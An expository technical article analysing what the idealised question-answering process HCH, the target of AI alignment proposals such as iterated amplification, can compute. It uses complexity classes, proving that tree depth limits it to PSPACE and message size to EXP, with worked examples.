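# What HCH Could Compute: Complexity Classes and Amplification

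## HCH and the complexity classes it is compared with

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process for answering questions. A person receives a question and may consult a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. The process forms a tree in which the person at the top consults copies of themselves, each copy may consult further copies, and answers travel back up until the person at the top can reply. Nobody could build such a tree out of real people at any interesting size, but HCH matters because several proposals for training AI systems aim at a system that answers as HCH would. A system that faithfully copies HCH can solve only the problems HCH can solve. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, offers a way to describe that limit.

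Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described HCH in January 2016, in a post that he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He wanted a precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment", and he said that HCH had plenty of problems but that he knew of nothing better. The definition fits in one line. Write H(q, M) for the answer that the person gives to question q with machine M at hand. HCH is then a machine M for which, for every question q,

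M(q) = H(q, M).

M appears on both sides of the equation. Any capability HCH has beyond an unaided person's comes from the M on the right-hand side, which the person can consult. If that side were just H(q), M would only copy an unaided person.

Ought, an organisation that studied how people can split up hard thinking tasks, gives a small example in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker with 15 minutes is given the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and, instead of calculating the whole product, asks "What is 300 × 5019?". Another copy of the worker answers that sub-question and may ask sub-questions of its own. The first worker only has to combine the replies. Ought gives such a tree a budget of n calls to the worker, and HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

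An M that satisfies this kind of equation is a fixed point, and there may be more than one. In a comment under Christiano's post, cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if the person answers a question by asking M the same question and repeating the reply, the equation becomes M(q) = M(q), which any answer satisfies. So the equation determines HCH only if the person uses M sensibly, a condition that appears again below in the definition of what HCH can solve.

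*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that can be seen as an attempt to approximate HCH. A person H answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI system X, and X then learns to predict the answers of this combination, written Amplify^H(X). As the cycle repeats, X learns from a target slightly more capable than itself. If training reached a stable point where X and Amplify^H(X) gave the same answers, X would satisfy the HCH equation and approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

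### Machines and classes

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary program can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

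Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems and ask how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of n. Exponential time allows up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of "feasible", partly because it is robust. The same problems qualify under any reasonable model of a computer, and a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time, provided the inputs it passes stay polynomial in size.

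The classes that come up in the study of HCH are these, from the smallest to the largest.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every yes has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can some choice of true and false for its variables make this logical formula true? |
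| Polynomial hierarchy | A fixed number of alternating "there exists" and "for all" stand in front of a polynomial-time check | Does some circuit with at most k gates compute the same function as this circuit? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it with polynomial memory, however long that takes | TQBF: is this formula, with any number of alternating "there exists" and "for all", true? |
| EXP | An algorithm solves it in exponential time | Does this program answer yes within t steps, where the input gives t in ordinary digits? |
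| NEXP | Every yes has a certificate, perhaps exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | A small circuit specifies which of 2ⁿ points have a link between them. Can three colours cover the points so that no linked pair matches? |
| R | Some program always halts with the right answer | Is this statement about whole numbers, which uses addition but no multiplication, true? |
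| RE | Some program confirms every yes but may run forever on a no | Does this program ever halt? |

For the NP problem, the certificate is a choice of values for the variables. With 200 variables, it is a list of 200 trues and falses. Anyone can substitute them and check whether the formula holds, although finding the list may require searching through 2²⁰⁰ candidates. The circuit problem is harder to certify. Presenting a smaller circuit is not enough, because the two circuits must agree on every possible input, and there are exponentially many. The claim has the form "there exists a small circuit such that for all inputs the outputs match", and its two quantifiers place the problem on the second level of the hierarchy.

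TQBF, short for "true quantified Boolean formulas", removes the limit on the number of quantifiers. Their order matters, since "for every y there exists an x that differs from y" is true of truth values, but "there exists an x that differs from every y" is false. To decide such a formula, a machine can try both values of the first variable, then both values of the second within each of those, and so on, reusing the same memory every time it backs up. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so TQBF is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, which means that for any other PSPACE problem, a polynomial-time algorithm can translate each instance into a TQBF formula with the same answer. A scheme that solves TQBF can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE if the instances are translated first.

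The EXP example relies on how compactly digits encode a number. A hundred digits are enough to write a t near 10¹⁰⁰, so a short input can specify a very long computation. R and RE have no time limits. The halting problem is the natural example for RE. If you run the program and it halts, the answer is yes, but waiting can never establish that the answer is no.

An oracle is a black box that a Turing machine can query in the middle of a computation. The machine writes a question and the answer appears in a single step, though writing the question and reading the answer still take the machine time. In the HCH equation, H is a machine with M as its oracle.

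### Which classes provably differ

Each class in the table contains the one above it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R ⊆ RE.

Most of these inclusions follow from the definitions, but showing that PSPACE lies inside EXP takes a short argument. A machine with s memory cells and k symbols can fill those cells in at most kˢ ways, and including its states and head positions multiplies this by a comparatively small factor. If the machine returned to an earlier configuration, it would loop forever, so a machine that halts does so within exponentially many steps.

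Some of these inclusions are known to be strict. The time hierarchy theorem proves that P and EXP differ. An exponential-time algorithm can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm on that algorithm's own description and then give the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can agree with it on every input. A subtler version of the argument proves that NP and NEXP differ. Simply reversing the answer fails there, because the opposite of "some certificate works" is "no certificate works", which is not a claim of the same form. R is strictly larger than NEXP, since the statements about addition in the table require more than exponential time, even for checking certificates. Turing's proof that no program decides the halting problem separates R from RE.

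Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, that PSPACE differs from EXP, or that EXP differs from NEXP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that these classes are distinct. P is known to differ from EXP, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved which.

A machine that merely imitates a polynomial-time H solves exactly the problems in P. If someone proves that HCH solves everything in PSPACE, then HCH can solve more than H, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, which is very widely believed but unproved. A proof that HCH solves everything in EXP would need no such assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P. It would establish that consultations let HCH solve problems that H could not solve alone.

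### An algorithm in the person's place

None of this applies to a real human Hugh, because a theorem needs a formal description of its subject and there is none of a person. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways researchers use the idea, identifies this as the obstacle to treating HCH as a model of computation. Christiano could leave the human as a black box in his own arguments, but those arguments then depend on guarantees that the black box is "cooperative", "intelligent" or "reasonable", and formalising those words may be as hard as formalising good judgment. A second obstacle, less often mentioned, is that complexity classes describe how the time or memory a computation needs grows as its input grows without limit, and a particular person, whose lifetime and memory are finite, cannot handle inputs of unlimited size.

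*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) provided the way around both. Debate is an oversight method in which two competing AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who is a human in the paper's proposal. To gain intuition about debate, the paper replaces the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, also called H, and gives the AI systems unlimited computing power. Supervision is then the only bottleneck, so one can ask what can be achieved with a weak supervisor's signal.

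Irving and colleagues matched ways of using H's judgement to a series of complexity classes, each containing the one before. If H answers questions directly, the scheme can solve problems in P. They liken this to supervised learning, where a model copies a human's answers. If a model proposes an answer and H only checks it, the scheme can solve problems in NP. They liken this to reinforcement learning, where the model can find answers H could not, as long as H can recognise a good one. If a rival system can raise objections and the two systems reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, the scheme can solve problems in the polynomial hierarchy, with each added round reaching a higher level. With polynomially many rounds, it reaches PSPACE.

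PSPACE can be described either as the class of problems solvable through adversarial games of polynomial length or as the class solvable by recursion of polynomial depth. Near the end of the same paper, Irving and colleagues matched debate with the first description and amplification with the second, and expected the two methods to have similar power "at least in theory". They gave no separate proof for amplification. Their comparison also assumes that the recursion is only polynomially deep, which the equation M(q) = H(q, M) does not require.

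Because H can be an "arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm", it can be a different algorithm for each problem. In real oversight, the algorithm corresponds to instructions that a designer writes for the person, specifying which sub-questions to ask for each kind of question and how to combine the replies. The theorems concern what some set of instructions could achieve if the person followed it exactly. They don't cover whether a person would think of the instructions unprompted or could follow them for long. Christiano and colleagues also substituted an algorithm for the person in their experiments, where hand-coded rules broke up puzzles such as finding the distance between two points of a 64-point network. They acknowledged that the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

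Irving and colleagues wrote that the arguments are "analogies only", and they did not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded that, in theory, the only limits could be the strength of the AI systems and the ability to train them, and that the human's signal need not be a limit. This conclusion is modest but useful, because if even perfect AI systems had been stuck at P or NP, that would have counted heavily against the method.

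### What it takes to access a class

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a single definition of what a proposal can solve, which allows HCH to be compared with debate and other proposals. It applies to proposals that train a model M by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far M's behaviour is from the training target. Such a proposal accesses a complexity class C if, for every problem in C, H has some strategy under which every M with optimal loss answers every instance of the problem correctly.

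The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets H's strategy depend on the problem but not on the particular instance, so the strategy cannot have the answers built in. Every optimal M must also be correct. If the loss had two minimisers, one correct and one not, a designer who knew only that training had succeeded would have no reason to trust the result.

In the HCH version of amplification, M is optimal exactly when M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, because the loss measures the mismatch between the two over a distribution that gives every question a nonzero probability. So HCH accesses C if, for each problem in C, H has a strategy that makes every solution of this HCH equation correct on that problem. Sending every question straight back to M doesn't work, because then every M solves the equation, including those that give wrong answers.

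The definition restricts only H. Each copy of H must finish in polynomial time, with a consultation counted as a single step plus the time to write the question and read the reply. M may use any amount of computation. The difference is clear when HCH is asked for the exact number of primes below 2ⁿ, a PSPACE problem that Irving and colleagues use to illustrate debate.

Suppose H counts the primes in a range by cutting the range in half, asking M about each half, and adding the two answers. If the range contains only one number, H tests it for primality and answers 1 or 0 without asking M. Any M that satisfies the HCH equation must then be right about single numbers, because H answers those alone. It must also be right about ranges of two, because H adds two right answers. The same argument applies to ranges of four, and so on up to 2ⁿ, so the equation has no wrong solution.

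When n = 100, the hardest thing any copy of H does is add two numbers of about a hundred binary digits or test one such number for primality. The longest chain of consultations has only 100 links, but the whole tree has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies. M could use a cleverer method than simulating the tree, since the equation constrains its answers but not how it finds them. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite still takes exponential time, on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, or around 10¹⁵ at n = 100. "HCH accesses PSPACE" thus means that a supervisor with polynomial time can set up the training so that the ideal result would be right, not that polynomial time is enough to produce that result.

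It also doesn't mean that H can check the answer. Someone who receives the count of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ from an optimal M has no quick way to confirm it, and can trust it only on the premise that M is optimal. Irving and colleagues make the same distinction for debate. A polynomial-time judge who judges answers directly can reach only NP, and going beyond NP depends on optimal play.

### Lower bounds and exact results

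A proof that a scheme accesses a class gives a lower bound on its power, because it shows that the scheme solves at least the problems in that class. Hubinger's results are all lower bounds. He first proved that one form of HCH accesses PSPACE and later that the same form accesses EXP. The theorems are consistent because the first did not set an upper bound, and a scheme that solves every problem in EXP also solves every problem in PSPACE.

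An exact characterisation also needs a proof that no strategy for H lets the scheme solve problems outside the class. The usual method is to show that an algorithm with the resources of that class could compute the scheme's answers. This is fairly easy for debate, because a machine with polynomial memory can check every possible sequence of polynomially many short statements, one after another, and determine who wins under perfect play. Debate in its basic form therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, which justifies the equality stated by Irving and colleagues. For HCH, the upper bound depends on details that the one-line definition leaves open, such as the maximum depth of the tree and the maximum length of a message.

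*Epistemology of HCH* classifies algorithms as "upper bounds" and impossibility results as "lower bounds", the reverse of the usage here. Both usages are legitimate, because an algorithm gives an upper bound on the resources a problem requires and a lower bound on what a scheme that runs it can do.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, questions and answers are plain strings of limited length. In strong HCH, messages may also contain pointers, which are short references to stored text of any length. H can follow a pointer or pass it on without reading all of the text.

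Those are the senses that matter for the complexity results, but writers have not used the names consistently. Christiano originally called the weak version just "HCH". According to *Epistemology of HCH*, people began to call it weak HCH after he published an extended version as "Strong HCH". Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, notes that most people used "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

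The meaning of "strong" also varies. Zhu describes agents that message one another directly and share an external memory. Ought associates strong HCH with the ability to ask the same copy a follow-up question, and lists pointers to data as a separate, simpler device. The two versions are closer in computing power than they appear, since Ought observes that recursion and pointers to data are already enough to simulate any Turing machine.

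## How the depth of the tree limits what it can compute

The depth of an HCH tree is the greatest number of nested consultations between the first question and a copy that consults nobody. The equation M(q) = H(q, M) sets no limit on depth, but any training process that could actually be run would have one. In a comment under Christiano's post, a reader builds HCH one level at a time, starting from a learned prediction of the person's unaided answers and training each further level on the one before, and points out that the unlimited version would take infinitely many rounds of training.

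The message cap stays fixed here so that only the depth varies. It limits every question and answer in the tree to a length polynomial in n, the length of the first question. Since H runs in polynomial time, a single polynomial p(n) bounds the running time of every copy. It also bounds the number of questions each copy can ask, because writing a question takes at least one step. Without the cap, there might be no such polynomial. If each copy wrote questions whose length was the square of the length of the question it received, questions ten levels down would have length n¹⁰²⁴.

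### Constant and logarithmic depth

Suppose first that the tree has at most k levels of consultation, where k is a fixed number, such as 3, that does not depend on the question's length n. The top copy asks at most p(n) questions, the copies that answer them ask at most p(n)² between them, and the bottom level has at most p(n)ᵏ copies. The whole tree has at most (k + 1) · p(n)ᵏ copies, each of which works for at most p(n) steps. The total number of steps is therefore polynomial in n, so one ordinary program can run the tree in polynomial time. HCH of constant depth therefore solves exactly the problems in P, which H could already solve alone.

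Complexity theorists write the one-level version of this fact as Pᴾ = P, meaning that an oracle for a problem in P doesn't let a polynomial-time machine solve any new problems. Ziegler lists it as a basic example in lecture slides on oracles. In *Beyond NP*, a survey of Larry Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow (2005) notes it at the bottom of the polynomial hierarchy.

P is a coarse measure, though. If each copy has n² steps and the tree is three levels deep, the total work can be on the order of n⁸ steps. At n = 100 that is about 10¹⁶ steps, against 10⁴ for a single copy. So a shallow tree may help a great deal with a particular question, even though it cannot solve any problem that lies outside P. (A fixed number of debate rounds is more powerful, because a debater can choose the best of exponentially many statements.)

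Now let the depth be log₂ n, so that doubling the length of the question adds one level. If p(n) = nᵃ for some fixed a, the bottom level has at most

(nᵃ)^(log₂ n) = 2^(a · (log₂ n)²)

copies. Theorists call this growth quasi-polynomial. It eventually exceeds every polynomial but remains far below 2ⁿ. With n = 1,024 and a = 1, it comes to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is a number with 309 digits. The bound follows from counting copies, and multiplying by the p(n) steps that each copy takes leaves the total quasi-polynomial.

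Many trees of logarithmic depth do much less work than this. If each copy asks only two questions, a tree with log₂ n levels has just n copies at the bottom, and the whole computation is in P. For example, averaging a million numbers by repeatedly halving the list takes 20 levels. Irving and colleagues observe that even taking the mean of a large data set requires a debate of at least logarithmic depth. HCH can be shallower because a copy may ask many questions at once. If each copy splits its list into a thousand parts, two levels are enough for a million numbers.

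A tree of logarithmic depth can go beyond P only by using this breadth, if it can at all. At n = 1,024, a copy can ask 1,024 questions, one for each setting of ten bits, and ten levels of such copies can try every setting of 100 bits. In general, the tree can search all strings of (log₂ n)² bits. No known polynomial-time algorithm can do every search of this kind, so logarithmic depth probably lets the tree solve some problems outside P. Such a tree probably can't solve every problem in NP, because a tree of logarithmic depth that decided whether any given formula can be made true would give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for that problem, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

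### Solving TQBF with polynomial depth

If the depth can be polynomial in n, HCH can solve TQBF, the problem of quantified formulas described above. The usual form puts all the quantifiers in front of a quantifier-free formula. *Restricted forms of TQBF that are PSPACE-complete* (Hadzilacos, 2025) explains that this loses no generality, because every quantified formula has an equivalent in that form.

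H follows these instructions:

1. If the formula has no quantifiers left, work out whether it is true and answer.
2. Otherwise, take the first quantifier and its variable x. Write out what remains of the formula with x set to true, and again with x set to false.
3. Ask one copy about each of the two formulas.
4. If the quantifier was "there exists", answer yes when at least one reply is yes. If it was "for all", answer yes only when both replies are yes.

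Step 4 combines the replies with OR for "there exists" and AND for "for all". The lecture notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* give the same procedure as a recursive program, with recursive calls in place of H's consultations. Translating quantifiers into AND and OR is standard. For example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use it in *Debate is efficient with your time* to recover the function that a debate decides from the judge's rule for picking a winner.

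Each copy only substitutes a value, writes two questions no longer than the one it received, and combines the two replies, so its work takes polynomial time. Each consultation removes one variable, so a formula with n variables needs a tree of depth n. The HCH equation has no wrong solution on this problem, by the same argument as for the count of primes, except that the base cases are formulas without quantifiers instead of single numbers.

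Fortnow credits Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer with proving that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. For any other problem in PSPACE, the top copy first translates its question into a quantified formula. The formula is at most polynomially longer than the question, so H's designer can choose a message cap that leaves room for it. Polynomial depth is therefore enough for HCH to access PSPACE.

A formula with three variables shows the procedure at work:

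∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y differs from z).

The question is whether there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes both conditions hold. The tree has 15 copies: one at the top, two that know x, four that know x and y, and eight at the bottom that know all three values. The table shows the answers as they move up the tree. Its first four rows also show the replies of the eight bottom copies, which just evaluate the formula.

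| Values already set | Next variable | Reply if it is true | Reply if it is false | Combine with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | ∃z | no | yes | OR | yes |
| x true, y false | ∃z | yes | no | OR | yes |
| x false, y true | ∃z | no | yes | OR | yes |
| x false, y false | ∃z | no | no | OR | no |
| x true | ∀y | yes | yes | AND | yes |
| x false | ∀y | yes | no | AND | no |
| none | ∃x | yes | no | OR | yes |

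When x and y are both false, "x or y" is false whatever z is, so both bottom copies answer no. That one case is enough for the copy with x false to answer no, because its quantifier is "for all". The top copy needs only one yes, and it gets one from the copy with x true. It learns only what those two replies imply about y and z.

### Replacing a long chain with a shallow tree

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, proves in another way that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, by having H simulate a Turing machine that uses polynomial memory. Each copy receives the machine's complete configuration (its state, tape and head position), carries out one step, and passes the new configuration to one further copy. When the machine halts, the copies pass its answer back up the chain.

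The proof is sound for HCH of unlimited depth, which the post assumes, but it doesn't show that polynomial depth is enough. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, and the chain has one level for every step, so a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 10³⁰ levels deep.

A small change makes the tree shallow. The question becomes "Starting from configuration c, what configuration is the machine in after 2ᵏ steps?" H asks one copy for the configuration after 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, then asks another copy to continue from there for 2ᵏ⁻¹ more. When k is 0, H carries out the single step itself. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps therefore takes only 100 levels. Irving and colleagues use the same halving for debates about long simulations, and the HCH version follows from the definitions. This method gives a second proof that polynomial depth reaches PSPACE, without any formulas. The number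 of copies hardly changes, since each step still needs a copy to perform it.

### Why polynomial depth cannot go beyond PSPACE

For the upper bound, a single machine can work out what the top copy of H will answer by running one copy at a time. It starts with the top copy. Whenever a copy asks a question, the machine saves that copy's workspace and runs the copy one level down that has to answer. When a copy finishes, the machine passes its answer to the copy above, erases the finished copy's workspace and reuses the space for the next consultation.

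At any moment, the machine stores only the copies on one path from the top of the tree to the copy it is running. If the tree has depth d(n), the path has at most d(n) + 1 copies. Each copy uses at most about p(n) cells of memory, because touching a cell takes a step. The total is therefore at most about (d(n) + 1) · p(n) cells, which is a polynomial whenever d(n) is. So every problem that HCH of polynomial depth can solve is in PSPACE. HCH of polynomial depth can also solve TQBF, so it solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.

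Computer scientists call this a depth-first walk. It explains why Irving and colleagues could list recursion over an exponentially large tree as a PSPACE problem, as long as the tree is only polynomially deep. The argument doesn't depend on AND and OR. The bound still holds if H chooses its second question after reading the first reply, combines long replies by any polynomial-time method, and asks many more than two questions. Letting every copy at the bottom consult another tree of polynomial depth adds no power, because the sum of two polynomial depths is still polynomial. Ziegler also lists the corresponding fact about oracles, that PSPACE with an oracle for a problem in PSPACE is still PSPACE.

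In the three-variable example, the walk visits all 15 copies but never stores more than four at once. For n variables, the tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 copies, and the longest path has n + 1. The last column of the table below shows how long the walk would take on a machine running a billion copies of H per second.

| Variables | Copies in the tree | Most copies stored at once | Time for the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
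| 10 | 2,047 | 11 | 2 microseconds |
| 30 | 2,147,483,647 | 31 | 2 seconds |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 101 | about 80 trillion years |

If each copy needed ten kilobytes, the walk for 100 variables would fit in about one megabyte. The walk can save time by skipping some copies, since a yes to the first half of a "there exists" question makes the other half unnecessary, but such skips are not guaranteed for every formula.

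### Searching for certificates

Problems in NP need only the OR half of the procedure. Suppose every yes answer has an n-bit certificate that H can check. The top copy asks whether a valid certificate begins with 0 and whether one begins with 1. Each copy below does the same for the next bit, and a copy that has all n bits runs the check. A tree of depth n tries all 2ⁿ certificates, so no copy has to guess one. For the 200-variable formula mentioned earlier, the tree has 200 levels.

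The copies can also include the certificate in their replies, since its n bits fit within the message cap. The top copy can then verify a yes by checking the certificate itself. It still has to trust the copies below when they report a no, because a no means that every branch failed, and there are too many branches for it to check.

As far as anyone knows, TQBF has no such check in general. *PSPACE-Complete Problems* illustrates this by considering what short evidence for a true formula would look like. In the example above, the evidence is a rule to make x true and set z to the opposite of y. With many variables, the evidence has to give a suitable choice for every combination of values of the earlier "for all" variables, and listing those choices can take exponential space.

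A broader tree can search for a certificate in fewer levels. With n = 1,024, a copy that sets ten bits at a time reduces the depth from 1,024 levels to 103. But no copy can ask more than p(n) questions, so a tree that tries all 2ⁿ certificates one by one needs a depth of at least about n / log₂ p(n), which grows almost in proportion to the length of the certificate.

### The 1981 theorem behind the result

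The exact match between polynomial depth and PSPACE was known before HCH. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied a generalised Turing machine that can branch into several next steps. The machine accepts at an "existential" branch if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and at a "universal" branch if all of them do.

They also describe the machine as a family of parallel processes, each communicating only with its parent and offspring. A process starts one offspring for every possible next step, combines their reports with OR or AND, and reports the result to its own parent. The TQBF tree has the same structure, with copies of H in place of the processes. The running time of an alternating machine is the length of its longest branch, however many branches there are, so a polynomial limit on alternating time corresponds to a polynomial limit on the depth of HCH.

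Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE. One half of their proof uses a depth-first walk that stores only the current configuration and its position in the tree. Obiedkov (2025) summarises this half the same way in *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a university lecture. The other half of the proof is that if a computation uses S cells of memory, an alternating machine can reproduce it in time proportional to S². The machine guesses the configuration at the halfway point, checks both halves in parallel, and repeats this within each half. This takes about S rounds of halving, with about S steps in each to write down a configuration.

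The halving is simpler in HCH than in an alternating machine. A process in an alternating machine can report only yes or no, so its parent must guess the midpoint, whereas a copy of H can ask for the midpoint and receive the whole configuration as a reply. This makes H's instructions easier to write, but the depth-first walk shows that it doesn't let HCH solve any problems outside PSPACE.

The theorem about polynomial time is one of a series in which alternation moves each class up one level. Alternating logarithmic space equals P, and alternating polynomial space equals EXP. A polynomial limit on space alone allows branches of exponential length, much as HCH with a message cap but no depth limit allows chains of exponentially many consultations.

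## How the size of messages limits what it can compute

Polynomial depth restricts HCH to PSPACE. If the tree can have any depth and only the message cap remains, HCH solves exactly the problems in EXP, provided every chain of consultations ends. The cap is still a fixed polynomial in n, the length of the first question, so each copy can read and write very little, even though a chain can now have exponentially many links.

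### Passing the whole tape along

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger's first proof uses a chain of copies to carry out a Turing machine's steps one by one. Every message in the chain contains the machine's whole tape along with the original problem, so the message cap limits the proof to PSPACE.

Hubinger proves that the chain gives the right answer by counting backwards from the end of the run. If the machine is one step from halting, H finds the answer without asking M. If it is two steps from halting, H repeats M's answer, which must be right, and so on back to the starting configuration. The machine always halts, so the starting configuration is a finite number of steps from the end.

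At each step, H looks up the rule and changes the state in constant time, but copying the tape takes time proportional to its length. Hubinger therefore assumes that the machine uses only polynomial memory, so that the tape always fits in a message. The proof uses the assumption nowhere else. The chain can follow a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a machine that runs that long may also write on 2¹⁰⁰ cells, and no message under the cap could hold that tape.

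### Asking about one cell at one time

A commenter on the same post sketched a way to avoid sending the tape. H asks whether cell x held a particular symbol at time t, and whether the head was on that cell then. Although the tape may be exponentially long, x and t can be written compactly. Any number below 2¹⁰⁰ fits in 100 binary digits, and if a machine runs for at most 2^(c·nᵏ) steps, its times and positions need only about c·nᵏ digits each. That is polynomial in n, so H's designer can choose a cap that leaves room for them.

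It is convenient to merge the reader's two questions into one: "What is in cell x at time t?" The reply gives the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. H answers as follows:

1. If t is 0, read the answer off the original input, a copy of which is part of every question. Cells beyond the input are blank, and the head is on cell 0 in its starting state.
2. Otherwise, ask what was in cells x − 1, x and x + 1 at time t − 1.
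3. If the head was on one of those cells, apply the machine's rule to find out what it wrote and where it went. If it was on none of them, cell x has not changed.

Three cells are enough because a Turing machine changes only the cell under its head and moves the head by at most one place per step.

The copy at the top doesn't know when the machine will halt or where the head will be. We therefore assume that the machine returns its head to cell 0 before it answers and then stays there, which at most roughly doubles the length of the run. The top copy writes down an upper limit T on the running time, asks what is in cell 0 at time T, and reads the machine's answer from the state.

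The argument used for the count of primes, with questions about time 0 as the base case, also shows that the HCH equation has no wrong solution here. HCH therefore accesses EXP. Because EXP is known to be larger than P, HCH can solve problems that H could not solve alone.

Hubinger agreed that he had "understated amplification" in the post. He was already adapting another of his EXP proofs, the one for market making, to amplification. Market making is a proposal in which one model predicts what H will conclude and a second model tries to change the prediction.

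The tree for this strategy has one level for every step of the machine, so it can be exponentially deep. The halving that made Hubinger's chain shallow doesn't help here, because a copy would have to report the machine's whole configuration at the halfway point, which no longer fits in a reply. Other tricks are unlikely to work either, because a version with polynomial depth would put every EXP problem in PSPACE, and hardly any complexity theorist believes that the two classes are equal.

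### A machine with three steps

Take a machine that checks whether the two digits of its input are the same. On the input 11 it uses three rules:

- In state "start", reading 1: write X, move right, and go into state "saw 1".
- In state "saw 1", reading 1: leave the 1, move left, and go into state "match".
- In state "match", reading X: stay on the cell and go into state "yes".

The table gives the machine's full history, which no copy of H ever sees.

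| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head in "start" | 1 | blank |
| 1 | X | 1, head in "saw 1" | blank |
| 2 | X, head in "match" | 1 | blank |
| 3 | X, head in "yes" | 1 | blank |

The top copy asks what is in cell 0 at time 3. There is no cell to the left of cell 0, so the copy that receives this question asks only about cells 0 and 1 at time 2. It learns that cell 0 held an X with the head in "match" and that cell 1 held a 1. It then applies the third rule and answers that cell 0 holds an X with the head in "yes".

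The copy that answers for cell 0 at time 2 asks about cells 0 and 1 at time 1. The replies are a plain X, and a 1 with the head in state "saw 1". The second rule moves the head left, so it arrives on cell 0 in state "match". The copy that answers for cell 1 at time 2 asks about cells 0, 1 and 2 at time 1, sees that the head leaves cell 1, and reports a plain 1. The copies that answer for time 1 ask about the input, which the copies below them read directly.

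Hubinger's own later write-up of the proof identifies cells by their distance from the head. Its printed instructions mistakenly return the old symbol for a cell that the machine has just overwritten. In this example, they would return a 1 for cell 0 at time 1, when the machine has already written an X there. The instructions also start the machine on a blank tape, so H needs to put the input on it. H can easily fix both problems because it knows the machine's rules and has the input, so the theorem still holds.

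Another reader of the first post found these proofs less compelling than the original one for debate. The debate proof works by narrowing in on a point of disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to encourage honesty in practice. But nobody expects a person to use HCH by simulating a Turing machine. In the worked example, the copy that looks at cell 1 at time 2 does not know that the machine is comparing digits, and it could do its job equally well if the machine were choosing chess moves. The proof shows that the format of weak HCH does not rule out exponential-time problems, but it does not help us find the sub-questions that a thoughtful person would ask.

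### Filling in a table of answers

For the upper bound, suppose messages use k different symbols and the cap is m symbols per message. There are then fewer than kᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. With two symbols and a cap of 20, for example, there are 2,097,151. Because m is a polynomial in n, the number of questions is exponential in n, but it is finite, so a single machine can work through all of them.

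The machine writes a table with one row for each possible question and leaves the answers blank. It then goes through the table repeatedly, running H on each question that has no answer yet. Whenever H consults M, the machine looks up the reply in the table. If that reply is still blank, the machine abandons the row until the next pass. If H finishes, the machine fills in the answer.

Every pass fills at least one row until the first question has its answer. If H gets stuck on the first question's row, H needs an answer from another blank row. H may be stuck on that row too, and need an answer from a third, and so on. These rows form a chain of consultations, and we assume every such chain ends, so this one must reach a row that H can finish.

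The machine therefore needs at most kᵐ⁺¹ passes, each with at most kᵐ⁺¹ runs of H, and each run takes at most p(n) steps plus the time to look up replies. The total time is at most exponential in n, so every problem that HCH can solve with a message cap and recursions that end is in EXP. The cell-by-cell strategy shows that HCH can solve every problem in EXP under the same conditions, so the two classes are equal.

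The table works because M(q) depends only on q. Two copies that receive the same question give the same answer, wherever they are in the tree, so the machine needs to compute that answer only once. This also limits the tree's depth. If a question came up twice in one chain, the later copy would do exactly what the earlier one did, and the chain would repeat forever. A chain that ends contains no repeated questions, so it has fewer than kᵐ⁺¹ links.

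### What repeated questions cost

In the worked example, the question about cell 0 at time 3 produces a tree of 21 copies, including the one that receives it. Those copies answer only 10 different questions, and five of the copies report the same digit, from cell 1 at time 0. The difference between the number of copies and the number of different questions grows quickly with the length of the run.

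| Steps of the machine | Different questions | Copies, if each question is asked afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 66 | 26,641 |
| 100 | 5,151 | about 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 1,024 | 525,825 | about 1.7 × 10⁴⁸⁷ |

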